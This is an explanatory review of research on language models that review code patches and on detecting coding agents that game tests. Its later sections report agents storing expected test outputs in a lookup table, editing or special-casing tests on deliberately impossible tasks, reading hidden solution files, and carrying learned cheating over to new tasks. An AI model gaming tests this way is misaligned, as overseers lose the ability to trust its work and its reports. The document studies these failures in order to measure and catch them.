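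Explanations in plain language did not improve the programmers' judgments overall. Poor explanations made them more confident but less accurate, multiplying the odds of a right answer by 0.58. A programmer who would otherwise be right 60% of the time would drop to about 47%.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which reviews written by a language model helped expert developers find more minor problems but no more of the serious ones. The reviews did not save the developers time or make them more confident. Counting all the problems found would have overstated how much the reviews helped.

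Some experiments use code with known faults but don't count how many the reviewers find. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) studied how people read code labelled as written by a language model. They injected faults into four short Python files and gave 32 software practitioners up to ten minutes to review each file. Participants looked at the labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% for more complex code, although people had written all of it. The researchers had told participants that they would not be assessed, and did not count the faults found, so the study doesn't show whether the extra attention helped participants find more faults.

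## Model reviewers judging real patches to software projects

People can rarely check a patch to a project of 400,000 lines in the time an experiment allows, so the experiments with human reviewers used short programs. Language models can review large numbers of patches to real projects. The faults can also be natural errors, with the project's tests used to label which patches are faulty. Two studies from late 2026 used this design. Guo and colleagues mainly varied the material a reviewer sees, while Shen and colleagues gave every reviewer the same material and varied the model and how much work it did.

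### Patches that leave something out

Guo and colleagues collected 411 traces. A trace records one agent's attempt at a task, including the patch, the steps the agent took, the output of its commands and usually a closing summary. The main set has 154 traces by GPT-5.4 on tasks from ten Python projects, and a second set has 59 by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The official tests rejected 101 of the 154 GPT-5.4 submissions. In 76 of these the patch left out some required behaviour, in nine it broke something that had worked before, and in 16 the agent had not changed the code at all. Each agent had only 12 turns to finish, so the failure rate is a poor measure of how well GPT-5.4 does in ordinary use.

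The other 198 traces, by GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, consist of 61 correct patches and 137 submissions with no changes. They test whether a reviewer accepts correct work and rejects empty submissions, but not whether it finds faults in a patch.

Omissions are hard to spot because a patch shows only what the agent changed. One task comes from Django, where a program can search a database for records with an empty field by setting an option called `isnull` to True or False. The task was to make Django reject any other value. The agent added a check that raises an error if the value is `not in (True, False)`. Python treats the integer 1 as equal to True, so 1 still passes the check and the patch fails the official test, even though the check looks right.

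The agent had also written a test that sets the option to 1 and expects an error. That test would have exposed the mistake, but the agent never got it to run and submitted the patch anyway.

### What the reviewer sees

Guo and colleagues gave reviewers four main kinds of material. The last column of the table shows how Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest of their six reviewers, judged the Django patch when given each kind.

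| Material | Contents | Verdict on the faulty Django patch |
|---|---|---|
| Patch alone | The issue and the changed lines | Accept |
| Full trace | Everything the agent did and wrote | Uncertain |
| Organised notes | Changed code set beside the requirements, with possible problems that nobody has checked | Reject |
| Official results | Whether the official tests passed | Reject |

Reviewers that saw only the patch missed most omissions. Llama-3.1-8B accepted all nine omissions in the first 32 traces, which the researchers had set aside to design the experiment, and GPT-4.1 had a catch rate of only 27%. Seeing the full trace helped little, perhaps because an omission is no easier to notice in a long record of sensible steps than in the patch. Qwen-2.5-32B, for example, caught 17% of omissions with the full trace.

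The organised notes on the Django patch happened to mention that the check might behave unexpectedly for 0 and 1, so Llama-3.1-8B had a good reason to reject it. But notes on correct patches also contain warnings. The notes on one correct patch to a PHP project listed a change as a warning partly because it edited a test file and contained words from the issue.

The next table gives the rates for three of the reviewers on the 122 GPT-5.4 traces that remained after the design stage, of which 90 were defective and 32 acceptable. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters. (GPT-4.1's size is not public.)

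| Reviewer | Catch rate, notes | False alarm rate, notes | Catch rate, official results | False alarm rate, official results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

With the notes, the reviewers could barely tell defective patches from acceptable ones. The catch rate minus the false alarm rate was −5 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 9 for Qwen3-235B and 7 for GPT-4.1, and none of the six reviewers scored above 10. With only 32 acceptable patches, differences this small could be due to chance.

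Guo and colleagues point out that Qwen3-235B had a lower catch rate than the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, and conclude that size does not consistently predict the quality of a review. But the catch rates alone are misleading here, because the models differed mainly in how readily they rejected patches. Llama-3.1-8B rejected about seven in ten patches of either kind, while Qwen3-235B rejected far fewer, and neither was very good at telling the two kinds apart.

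Three reviewers with the notes accepted only 12, 5 and 7 of the 61 correct patches in the other set. Llama-3.1-8B rejected 37 of the 61, whereas GPT-4.1 answered "uncertain" for 40, which a developer could send to a person.

### Why official results give an upper bound

The official results come from the same tests that supply the label, so rejecting every patch that failed an official test would match every label without a model. GPT-4.1's perfect score shows that it can read a test report but doesn't establish that it can judge a patch. A reviewer would not normally have this report, so Guo and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound on what a reviewer could achieve.

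Even so, some reviewers fell short of it. Qwen-2.5-72B rejected 47% of the acceptable patches. In a later run with explicit instructions to treat the official results as decisive, it rejected 40 of the 53 acceptable patches in the full set. The researchers audited 198 of its mistaken rejections and found that in 173, the model's reasons contradicted the evidence it cited. In one, it wrote that the tests had failed but quoted the lines that reported a pass.

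Llama-3.1-8B made the same kind of mistake on 10 of the 61 correct patches. In one case, all five of its votes were wrong. The issue for that patch described the old, faulty behaviour in detail, and the model seems to have confused this description with the test results. Guo and colleagues conclude that a program should act on clear test results instead of passing them to a small model to interpret.

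### When the notes name the missing piece

Guo and colleagues also prepared 101 controlled cases: 37 official fixes, the 34 altered fixes described earlier, each with one piece deleted, and 30 pilot cases labeled by automatic checks, logs or adjudication. In nine of the altered fixes, the deleted piece was an import, a line that loads code from elsewhere. In ten, it was the body of a function whose interface remained. The other 15 lacked a branch of the logic but still ran, which made them the hardest to spot.

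With the usual notes, GPT-4.1 caught 53% of these 15 cases and Llama-3.1-8B caught 7%. When the notes also named the missing piece, both caught all 15. Adding an empty section in the same format did not produce this improvement, so the information itself was responsible. This suggests that the main obstacle is finding an omission rather than understanding why it matters.

The test is easy, however, because every patch with a named omission really was faulty. In practice, something has to find the omissions first. Guo and colleagues tried having a model propose them, but without an independent check, its proposals led to the same trade-off between catching faulty patches and raising false alarms.

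### Reviewing without the official tests

The review procedure that Guo and colleagues built for ordinary use tries cheap automatic checks first and stops as soon as one gives a verdict:

1. If the agent changed no code, reject the submission.
2. If an automatic analysis of the code finds an error that the patch caused, such as a name that is used but never defined, reject the patch.
3. Have Gemini 2.5 Pro write a test from the issue and the patch under review, and discard it unless it fails on the unpatched project because the requested behaviour is missing. If it then fails on the patched project, reject the patch. If it passes, accept the patch.
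4. If no check has settled the matter, have Llama-3.1-8B review the patch five times and take the majority verdict. If there is no clear majority, answer "uncertain".

The condition in the second step matters because projects often contain old errors. Without it, the analysis would have rejected two correct patches among the 32 used for design.

On 121 of the remaining traces, the catch rate of 76%, the false alarm rate of 66% and the other published rates imply the counts below. (The researchers could not score one trace because its file was missing.)

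| | Rejected | Accepted | Uncertain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 68 | 15 | 6 | 89 |
| Acceptable | 21 | 4 | 7 | 32 |
| Total | 89 | 19 | 13 | 121 |

The procedure accepted 19 patches, of which 4 (21%) were correct, compared with 26% of all 121 submissions. A developer relying on its approval would therefore have done no better than by picking a patch at random. When the procedure gave a verdict, it was wrong 33% of the time. Rejecting every submission would have been wrong 26% of the time.

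The catch rate also includes about 15 submissions with no code changes, which the first step rejects automatically. Among submissions that contained a patch, the procedure rejected about 72% of the defective ones, only slightly more than the 66% of acceptable ones.

Guo and colleagues describe the procedure as a stress test, not a reliable reviewer. They report that every other practical method they tested either gave fewer verdicts or had a higher error rate. The automatic checks settled 36 cases and left 85 to Llama-3.1-8B, which raised 19 of the 21 false alarms. Results were similar on 59 traces by Gemini, with a catch rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 67%.

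### Why a failed test means more than a passed one

When a generated test failed on the patched project, the patch was defective 82% of the time, but when the test passed, the patch was correct only 30% of the time.

The two results differ because one test covers only part of what a patch must do. Failing a test of something the issue requires proves the patch wrong, but passing it shows only that the patch handles that one requirement. In one Django task, the generated test failed on the unpatched project and passed on the agent's patch, as expected of a correct patch. But the patch failed the official tests because it lacked other behaviour that the generated test did not check.

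A failed test can also be misleading if it is too strict. In another Django task, the generated test rejected both the agent's patch and the official fix because it required more than the issue did. Running a test on the official fix exposes this problem, but a reviewer in ordinary use doesn't have that fix.

The figures of 82% and 30% also depend on how many patches were faulty. About 70% of the submissions that contained a patch were defective, so a test that gave random results would have been right about 70% of the time when it failed a patch and 30% of the time when it passed one. Compared with that baseline, a pass was no evidence that a patch was correct, and a failure was modest evidence that it was wrong.

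Both figures probably rest on very few tests. The other published counts are consistent with 11 failures, 9 of them on defective patches, and 10 passes, 3 of them on correct patches. With samples this small, the true values could be from about 52% to 95% for failures and from 11% to 60% for passes. The argument that failures are more informative than passes is sound in principle, but there are too few tests here to estimate the difference precisely.

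Guo and colleagues tried to improve the tests. Rerunning 18 failed tests in a more faithful copy of each project's environment settled no further cases, so the problem was in the tests themselves. Better support for running and repairing tests raised the number of cases the tests settled from 13 to 16 out of 32, below the researchers' target. Tests written without access to the agent's patch did worse.

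### Three reviewers at three levels of effort

Every patch in the study by Shen and colleagues had already passed the official SWE-bench Verified tests, so a reviewer relying on those results would have accepted them all. Some of the patches were still wrong, and most of these plausible-but-wrong patches failed the SWE-ABS tests, which Yu and colleagues had strengthened with the help of the official fixes.

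The researchers took 90 patches to Django from public submissions by many coding agents. After corrections to the labels, 55 patches were wrong and 35 were correct. Three models in Anthropic's Claude 5.5 family, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, reviewed each patch at low, medium and high effort, for a total of 810 reviews. Effort is a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. Opus produced a median of about 2,900 tokens (pieces of text) per review at high effort, compared with 1,100 at low.

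The reviewers worked as agents inside a copy of the project. They could read any file, run commands, and write and run their own tests, but they had no internet access and could not see the scoring tests or the official fix. Their instructions were to reject a patch only if it failed to meet a requirement or had a functional defect that mattered.

| Reviewer | Effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Average cost per review |
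|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 37 (67%) | 2 (6%) | $0.044 |
| Opus 5.5 | Medium | 26 (47%) | 2 (6%) | $0.095 |
| Opus 5.5 | High | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 36 (65%) | 2 (6%) | $0.023 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Medium | 33 (60%) | 3 (9%) | $0.027 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | High | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 43 (78%) | 2 (6%) | $0.002 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Medium | 35 (64%) | 7 (20%) | $0.004 |
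| Haiku 5.5 | High | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) | $0.008 |

All three models accepted fewer wrong patches at high effort than at low. Nearly all of Opus's improvement came between low and medium effort, while more of Sonnet's came between medium and high. Haiku improved about equally at both steps but raised many more false alarms at medium.

At low effort, Opus did no recorded reasoning in 18 of its 90 reviews, and it accepted the patch in all 18. Twelve of those patches were correct, so its low false alarm rate at this setting came partly from accepting patches without much checking.

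Even the best setting would only modestly raise the share of patches that are correct. Shen and colleagues estimate that about 17% of the Django patches that pass the SWE-bench Verified tests are wrong, so about 83% are correct without any reviewer. Among the patches Opus accepts, 87.5% would be correct at low effort and 91.2% at high effort.

### The preregistered part

Only the Opus results come from a preregistered study, in which researchers publicly file their hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. This prevents them from choosing the tests that happen to give the best results. Shen and colleagues filed three hypotheses about Opus:

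- High effort accepts fewer wrong patches than low. The data supported this: high effort caught 13 wrong patches that low effort missed, and low effort caught one that high effort missed.
- Medium effort accepts at most 15 percentage points more wrong patches than high. The data supported this too, with a difference of 1.8 points and a 95% interval from −6.5 to 10.8.
- Medium effort costs at least 30% less than high. It cost only 20% less, so the data did not support this.

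The researchers wrote a plan for Sonnet and Haiku but never filed it, and they replaced its hypotheses with the three above after collecting the data. The results for these two models are therefore exploratory, as are all the comparisons between models. In the same tests, the benefit of high over low effort met the threshold for Haiku but narrowly missed it for Sonnet. The researchers could not show for either model that medium effort was about as accurate as high.

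The lead author, Zax Shen, develops Trust My Bot, a coding tool that has a model review each patch, and a second author belongs to the same organisation. Claude Opus 5.5, the best-scoring reviewer, wrote the analysis scripts, computed the statistics and drafted the paper. The authors say they reviewed the work and take responsibility for it. The main finding is unfavourable to the product, since every reviewer accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches. The data and code for the main results are public, so others can recompute the rates, but many of the exploratory findings rest on judgments by Claude models that no person checked.

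### Labels corrected after the reviews

Shen and colleagues started with 60 patches labeled wrong and 30 labeled correct. After the reviews, they rechecked all 90 against seven written rules and changed 11 labels. Of the eight patches relabeled correct, seven had failed a test of a detail that the issue did not specify, such as the name of a helper function, and one had failed a broken test. The three relabeled wrong did not handle some input that the official fix handled but no test covered.

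Language models applied the rules, each of the three authors checked 30 patches, and the lead author made the final decisions. The preregistration had fixed the original labels, so changing them departed from the plan. The change could also have favoured the reviewers, since their verdicts were already known.

The results are less favourable under the original labels, with Opus accepting 72% of wrong patches at low effort and 55% at both medium and high, while its false alarms rose from 3 to 5 out of 30. The corrections changed the catch rates but not the outcomes of the three hypotheses for any model, so the conclusion that effort helps holds under either set of labels.

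A separate mistake removed three patches from the sample. The researchers reran the tests to confirm each label, but their program misread some of Django's logs and discarded these three. All three models later reviewed the patches at every effort level and accepted them in all 27 reviews. Under the corrected rules, two of the patches are wrong and one is correct, so putting them back would slightly raise some of the error rates.

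### Tests that may require too much

The corrections left open whether the patches labelled wrong had failed to do something the issue requires. Shen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge whether the issue requires the behaviour that the failing SWE-ABS test checks. Of the 55 patches labelled wrong, it judged the behaviour to be required for only 6, not required for 32, and unclear for 14. The other three had no failing test.

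If the issue doesn't require the behaviour, a reviewer who accepts the patch may be right. At high effort, Opus accepted one of the 6 patches that clearly broke a requirement and 17 of the 32 that may not have. Much of the benefit of effort also came from those 32 patches. When the researchers left them out, 23 wrong patches remained, and the data no longer supported either hypothesis about accuracy for any model, partly because the sample was smaller.

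The published counts also allow a harsher test, in which the 32 doubtful patches count as correct:

| Opus | Catch rate, study's labels | False alarm rate, study's labels | Catch rate, 32 counted as correct | False alarm rate, 32 counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 33% | 6% | 43% | 15% |
| High effort | 55% | 6% | 65% | 25% |

High effort widens the gap between the two rates by about 22 points under the study's labels, but by only 11 if the 32 patches are counted as correct, because many of the extra rejections then become false alarms. The true figure could be either of these or anything in between. The same model was both the best reviewer and the judge of what each issue requires, so it may have treated the same details as important in both roles.

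The reviewers' reasons suggest that they often noticed the disputed behaviour. Claude models compared each review with a description of the known defect. Reviewers named the defect in 146 of the 205 rejections of wrong patches and partly named it in another 23, so most rejections had a relevant reason. But they also named it in 111 of the 290 acceptances, perhaps passing those patches because they judged that the issue did not require anything more.

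The false alarms are also not all clearly mistakes. In 18 of the 27 rejections of correct patches, the reviewer reported a real defect that the official fix also has. An experimenter who treats the official fix as correct by definition has to count these rejections as mistakes.

### Reviewers that remember the fix

Reviewers, like author models, may have memorized official fixes. To test Opus for memorization, Shen and colleagues gave it only the text of an issue, without the code or any tools, and asked it to write the official fix. They measured the share of the fix's changed lines that Opus reproduced, excluding lines that already appear in the issue.

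Opus reproduced 67% of these lines, and all of them for 38 of the 67 issues that had any. The researchers treat a high score as a sign that the model remembers the fix, because it should not be able to derive the lines from the issue alone. A short fix in Django's usual style may still be easy to guess, so the test probably counts some good guesses as memories. A second run gave 73.5%, and nine issues changed groups.

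In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), human experts tested for the same problem by revealing an issue's description to a model piece by piece and checking whether the model's answers contained task details it had not yet seen.

Opus did worse on issues where it had reproduced the whole fix, although remembering the fix might be expected to help a reviewer notice where a patch differs from it. At high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong patches on these issues and 31% on issues where it had reproduced only part of the fix. At medium effort, the figures were 64% and 27%. Shen and colleagues suggest that Opus may accept a patch because it resembles the fix it remembers. However, the two groups contain only 28 and 26 wrong patches, and the well-remembered issues may have been harder to review.

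### Reviewer size, effort and access to checks

The two studies seem to disagree about how much the choice of reviewer matters. The six reviewers in Guo and colleagues' study come from different developers and differ in age, training and size, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of size. Shen and colleagues compared three models from one family. Opus at medium or high effort agreed best with the labels, but Haiku at high effort rejected 27 of the 55 wrong patches at about 8% of the cost of Opus at medium effort, which rejected 29. The sample is too small to show whether the two are equally good. The patch explained far more of the variation in catches than the model and effort level did.

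Only Shen and colleagues tested effort. The closest comparison in the other study is the number of votes, where going from five to eleven changed the share of correct decisions by only one to three points on average. Higher effort differs from extra votes because the model can look for more material rather than just reread the same material. In Shen and colleagues' study, Opus ran a median of one test command per review at low effort and two at medium. The design can't separate the benefit of these checks from the benefit of longer reasoning.

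Access to a decisive check made the largest difference in either study, at least for reviewers that could read the result correctly, so the results are hard to apply in fields where no such check exists. Reviewers that can run code may still lack a good check. Guo and colleagues let GPT-4.1 read files and run commands on 40 of GPT-5.4's patches, but GPT-4.1 ran less than one command per patch on average. It reached a verdict on 55% of the patches, and 36% of those verdicts were wrong. The reviewers in Shen and colleagues' study could all write their own tests, but they still missed many faults that the stronger tests exposed.

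It is tempting to compare the 76% catch rate of Guo and colleagues' procedure with the 55% that Opus reached at high effort and conclude that a small model with automatic checks did better. The rates measure different things:

| | Guo and colleagues' procedure | Shen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong submissions | Fail the official tests, or contain no changes | Pass the official tests |
| Source of the label | Official SWE-bench tests | SWE-ABS tests, with 11 corrections by hand |
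| Projects | Ten Python projects | Django |
| Reviewer's access to the code | The patch, the trace and automatic checks | The whole project, with tools |
| Possible verdicts | Accept, reject or uncertain | Accept or reject |
| False alarm rate | 66% | 6% |

The labels even conflict. Every wrong patch in Shen and colleagues' original sample had passed the official tests, so Guo and colleagues would have labelled it acceptable. If the 32 patches that Guo and colleagues labelled acceptable resemble the ones Yu and colleagues tested, about six would fail the stronger tests, and rejecting them would count as false alarms. Six patches are too few to explain all 21 of the review procedure's false alarms.

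### Stronger authors

Neither study shows how well reviewers perform as author models grow stronger. Guo and colleagues chose reviewers that were smaller or older than GPT-5.4 but did not measure the difference in ability. Shen and colleagues drew patches from many agents without pairing weaker reviewers with stronger authors or comparing the agents' strength with the reviewers'. Their results therefore show how a capable model reviews ordinary patches.

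*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) comes closer to this question by keeping the reviewers fixed while the author models become stronger. Three models judged patches from 35 agents on the same 250 SWE-bench Verified issues, seeing only the issue and the patch. The agents used the same basic software but mostly different models. The reviewers accepted failed patches more often when they came from stronger agents, even when Li compared patches for the same task. In a follow-up with eight agents built on other software, the ranking of agents by strength had an average correlation of 0.94 with their ranking by how often the reviewers accepted their failed patches, where 1 is a perfect match. The gap between how often the reviewers accepted correct and failed patches also narrowed as the agents improved.

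The natural explanation is that stronger agents make mistakes that are harder to see, but overly strict tests could produce the same pattern because they account for a larger share of a strong agent's failures. Li treats the test results as an imperfect reference. People have not yet reviewed the patches independently, so the size of the effect on truly faulty patches is uncertain.

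## Catching coding agents that write for the tests

The experiments described so far use hidden tests to score a reviewer, but researchers also use them to check the author model. An agent that can run the visible tests may make them pass without doing the task, for example by storing the expected answers or changing the tests. Researchers call this reward hacking, or gaming the tests. An overseer who relies on the visible tests would approve the code.

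### The gap between visible and hidden tests

The usual measure is the difference between two pass rates:

gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

A program that passes 57 of 60 visible tests and 54 of 90 hidden ones has pass rates of 95% and 60%, so the gap is 35 percentage points. The visible tests make this program look much better than it is. But the gap doesn't prove that the author model gamed the visible tests, because an honest mistake can produce the same gap.

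Suppose the task is the leap-year function again, with 2023 and 2024 as the visible tests. One agent writes the honest one-line function that forgets the century rule. Another writes a function that returns True for 2024 and False for every other year. Both pass the visible tests, and their gaps depend on which years the hidden tests check:

| Hidden tests | Gap, honest function | Gap, gamed function |
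|---|---|---|
| 2004, 2008, 2012, 2016 | 0 points | 100 points |
| 1700, 1800, 1900, 2100 | 100 points | 0 points |

The first set of tests exposes the gamed function. In the second set, the gamed function passes every test, since none of those four years is a leap year, and the honest function fails every test. Hidden tests that are too weak or too strict also distort the gap, as they do labels. To establish that an agent gamed the tests, researchers have to inspect the code or design a task in which honest work can't produce the same result.

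### Testing features together

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap on 30 tasks in which an agent builds a whole system from a written specification. The smallest system is a parser for the JSON data format, about 1,500 lines in the researchers' reference version, and the largest is an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines.

Each task has an average of 59 visible tests, which check one feature at a time, and 93 hidden tests, which mostly combine features. For a database, separate visible tests check whether the program can select records, join two tables and group the results, while a hidden test may require all three in one query. The specification includes a warning that people will use the system this way, and the reference version passes both sets of tests.

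Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their hidden scores varied widely. According to the paper's abstract, the gap between visible and hidden scores grows by 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size. The main text gives the figure as 27 points and applies it to the 90th percentile of the gap, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed. Going from a 3,000-line task to a 30,000-line one would therefore add about 27 points to the gap in a bad run, not in a typical one. Code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

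### How much of the gap is gaming

Zhao and colleagues count any positive gap as reward hacking, but some of their own examples don't fit that description. One agent's database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. It handled each feature in a separate piece of code, and the pieces could not share the information that a combined query needs. The researchers say this was not deliberate. In the selection of programs they inspected, they found deliberate gaming was rare and failures to combine features were much more common.

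An author model can produce such a gap honestly, without tailoring its code to the tests. Suppose its program handles each feature correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors. The program passes 95% of tests that use one feature. A test that combines four features passes only if all four work, which happens about 81% of the time (0.95⁴), so the gap is 14 points.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler of 186,000 lines. Claude Opus 4.6 had written it under human supervision, using a different set of tests, so the model could not have tailored it to SpecBench's visible tests. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Most of its failures were on hidden tests containing invalid C code, which a compiler should reject. The tests used during development had contained only valid programs.

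The clearest case of gaming also involved a C compiler. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in a 2,900-line table and looked them up. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure around the agent favoured the version with the higher visible score, so it selected the table. One gamed attempt among many honest ones can therefore become the final result if a program selects the winner by its visible score.

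Stronger models had smaller gaps on average, which suggests that much of the gap reflects how hard it is to build a coherent system. Showing the agents some combined tests helped on some tasks but not others. On the database task the gap fell from 35 points to 9, but that task has only 11 hidden tests, each worth about 9 points. On the compiler task the gap grew by 25 points.

### A model judge for short programs

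In *EvilGenie* (2026, first released in 2025), Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld compared several ways of detecting gaming. They gave three coding agents 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems. The agents were Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each agent worked in a folder with the visible tests and the script that ran them, and could change both. Gabor and colleagues held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agents.

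Gabor and colleagues flagged submissions with three automatic methods: the hidden tests, a check for changes to the test files, and a language model that read the problem and the final code. People then reviewed the submissions that any method had flagged. Nine problems had faulty tests, such as ones that rejected some correct answers, and they reported those problems separately.

Fourteen submissions passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one. On review, seven were gaming and four were honest mistakes, either a slow algorithm or a missed edge case. The other three were heuristic solutions, which use a shortcut that works on many inputs but not all. The published percentages imply that only two of the seven gamed submissions were for the 145 sound problems. An experimenter who treated every such failure on those problems as gaming would have been wrong more than half the time, even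 if calling a heuristic solution gaming counts as only half wrong.

The hidden tests also missed some cases. Three heuristic solutions by Claude passed every visible and hidden test. Some submissions contained stored answers but failed even the visible tests, so they didn't show the expected gap between visible and hidden test results.

The check for changed files had a different weakness, because it also flagged changes that did not raise the score. Gemini sometimes deleted the test script after its program had passed, apparently to tidy up. The deletions were unwanted, but its solution was correct each time.

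The judge, GPT-5, did better. On the sound problems, it wrongly flagged one legitimate solution and missed no known case. On the nine faulty problems, it made two errors of each kind, most of them debatable. The hidden tests added little once the judge had read the code, because stored answers are easy to recognise in a short program.

The Codex and Claude submissions used to score the judges included only 12 confirmed cases of gaming. GPT-5 caught 10 of them, which is compatible with a true catch rate from about 52% to 98%. The measured rate may also be too high, because people checked only a sample of the submissions that no method had flagged and so probably didn't count any gaming that every method missed.

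### Why the two studies can both be right

Hidden tests appear essential in SpecBench but nearly redundant in EvilGenie because the two studies measured different things. EvilGenie measured whether an agent had gamed the tests, which a reader can often see in the code. SpecBench measured how far the visible tests overstated a program's quality, whatever the reason. For example, a large database whose parts don't work together may contain nothing that looks like cheating, but a test that uses the parts together will fail.

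The hidden tests also differed. In EvilGenie they were drawn at random from the same set as the visible ones, so a shortcut that passed the visible tests was likely to pass the hidden ones too. In SpecBench they checked combinations that the visible tests left out. Holding back a random share of the tests works well for catching stored answers but poorly for finding faults that no test in the set covers.

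Gabor and colleagues expect gaming to be harder to recognise in large projects than in contest problems. In *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), model reviewers caught 86% to 89% of gamed solutions to contest problems, but only 42% to 65% of those in software projects.

### Tests that contradict the task

Zhong and colleagues knew which solutions were gamed because they had made the tasks impossible to pass honestly. They took problems from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench and had a model change the tests to conflict with the task description. In one version, the model changed the expected output of a single test, and in the other it added a test that contradicted an existing one. For example, one contest problem was to count the integers in a range that meet certain conditions. The right answer for one input was 2, but the altered test required 3.

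The agents could read and edit the tests. Zhong and colleagues told them to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the two conflicted. An agent that obeyed would fail the tests, so the researchers counted any pass as a violation. For the software tasks, they discarded altered tests that the official fix or the unpatched project could pass.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the software tasks with one altered test and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of contest problems with one altered test. The agents' methods included editing the tests, treating the tested inputs as special cases, and interfering with how a test compares two values.

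These rates depend heavily on the instructions. On contest problems with contradictory tests, stricter wording reduced GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. The loosest wording told the agent to follow the description and also to pass all the tests, which was impossible, so a pass under it is weaker evidence of misconduct. Letting agents hand the task to a person also lowered GPT-5's rate on software tasks with contradictory tests, from 54% to 9%.

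Gabor and colleagues object that in many of the violations, the agent corrected a wrong test. This broke the instructions, but a developer might have welcomed it. The rate therefore measures how often an agent disobeys a specific instruction in order to pass the tests, which is narrower than a general tendency to deceive an overseer.

Hiding the tests reduced the pass rate on the impossible software tasks to nearly zero. According to a footnote in the conference version of *ImpossibleBench*, most of the remaining passes seemed to come from solutions general enough to allow for unexpected tests. A few passes on impossible tasks may therefore not involve cheating. Hiding the tests also made agents do worse on the original, possible tasks, so an experimenter who hides all the tests to prevent gaming gets weaker programs to review.

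### Recording access to the answers

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) recorded one kind of gaming directly in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. For each of 89 coding and command-line tasks from the Terminal Bench benchmark, they put the reference solution and scoring tests in a folder the agent could open, and software logged every access to those files. This method needs neither a judge to interpret the agent's work nor a gap between two scores.

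Roth and colleagues ran five models on every task with five prompts. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent accessed the solution or the tests under three of these prompts.

| Model | No warning | General warning against unintended solutions | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
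| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic condition, because a developer can ask an agent not to cheat but can't list weaknesses that nobody has found yet. Each figure comes from fewer than 90 runs, so a rate of 17% could easily be off by eight points either way, and small differences between models may be due to chance.

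The rates are a lower bound on gaming, since an agent that games a task without touching the folder leaves no entry in the log. But access doesn't always show an intent to cheat. Roth and colleagues describe a note in the folder as telling agents not to explore it, but the text they print only explains what the files are for. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read the tests, which contained the solution, and offered to redo the task without them. This run counts the same in the log as one where an agent copies the solution and doesn't report it.

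Four of the five models (all but Gemini) also took the two earlier tests of gaming. They gamed 78% to 100% of the ImpossibleBench tasks and at most 2% of the EvilGenie ones. GLM-5.2 had the highest gaming rate of the four on the new benchmark and the lowest on ImpossibleBench. A model's rate on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to its rate on another, and a single test isn't enough for an experimenter to call an author model honest.

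### Whether gaming spreads from a small task

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studis whether a model that learns to game one simple task will also game others. The task is a number game in which the model has to combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The model returns two files, one with its solution and one with the test, and can cheat by changing either. The researchers can check the arithmetic against the original problem, so they know exactly when a pass is false.

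They first trained small models on examples written by o4-mini, keeping every example that passed the test. About 1.2% of these 15,599 examples had passed by cheating. They then trained the models further by rewarding them for passing the test. After both stages, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96% of the number problems, although it had not learned to cheat when trained by reward alone. Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever cheated after the same two stages.

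Khalifa and colleagues then gave three of the trained models problems from HumanEval, a set of short function-writing tasks, and from the practice site LeetCode. The models could see up to three tests per problem, and the rest were hidden. GPT-5 nano, a small language model, classified each solution as gamed or not based on the code and both sets of tests. The researchers did not count a solution as gamed just because it passed the visible tests and failed hidden ones. In one LeetCode problem, a program had to add up periods of time that sometimes overlapped, and the model wrote a general method with an ordinary bug. The method handled overlaps wrongly but passed the visible tests because they contained no overlaps.

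Among HumanEval solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that gamed them rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The third model, Qwen3-8B, reached 17%. On the harder LeetCode problems, the rates after training were 10% to 14%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had mostly replaced the test in the number game, but the gamed solutions on HumanEval stored or guessed the visible answers.

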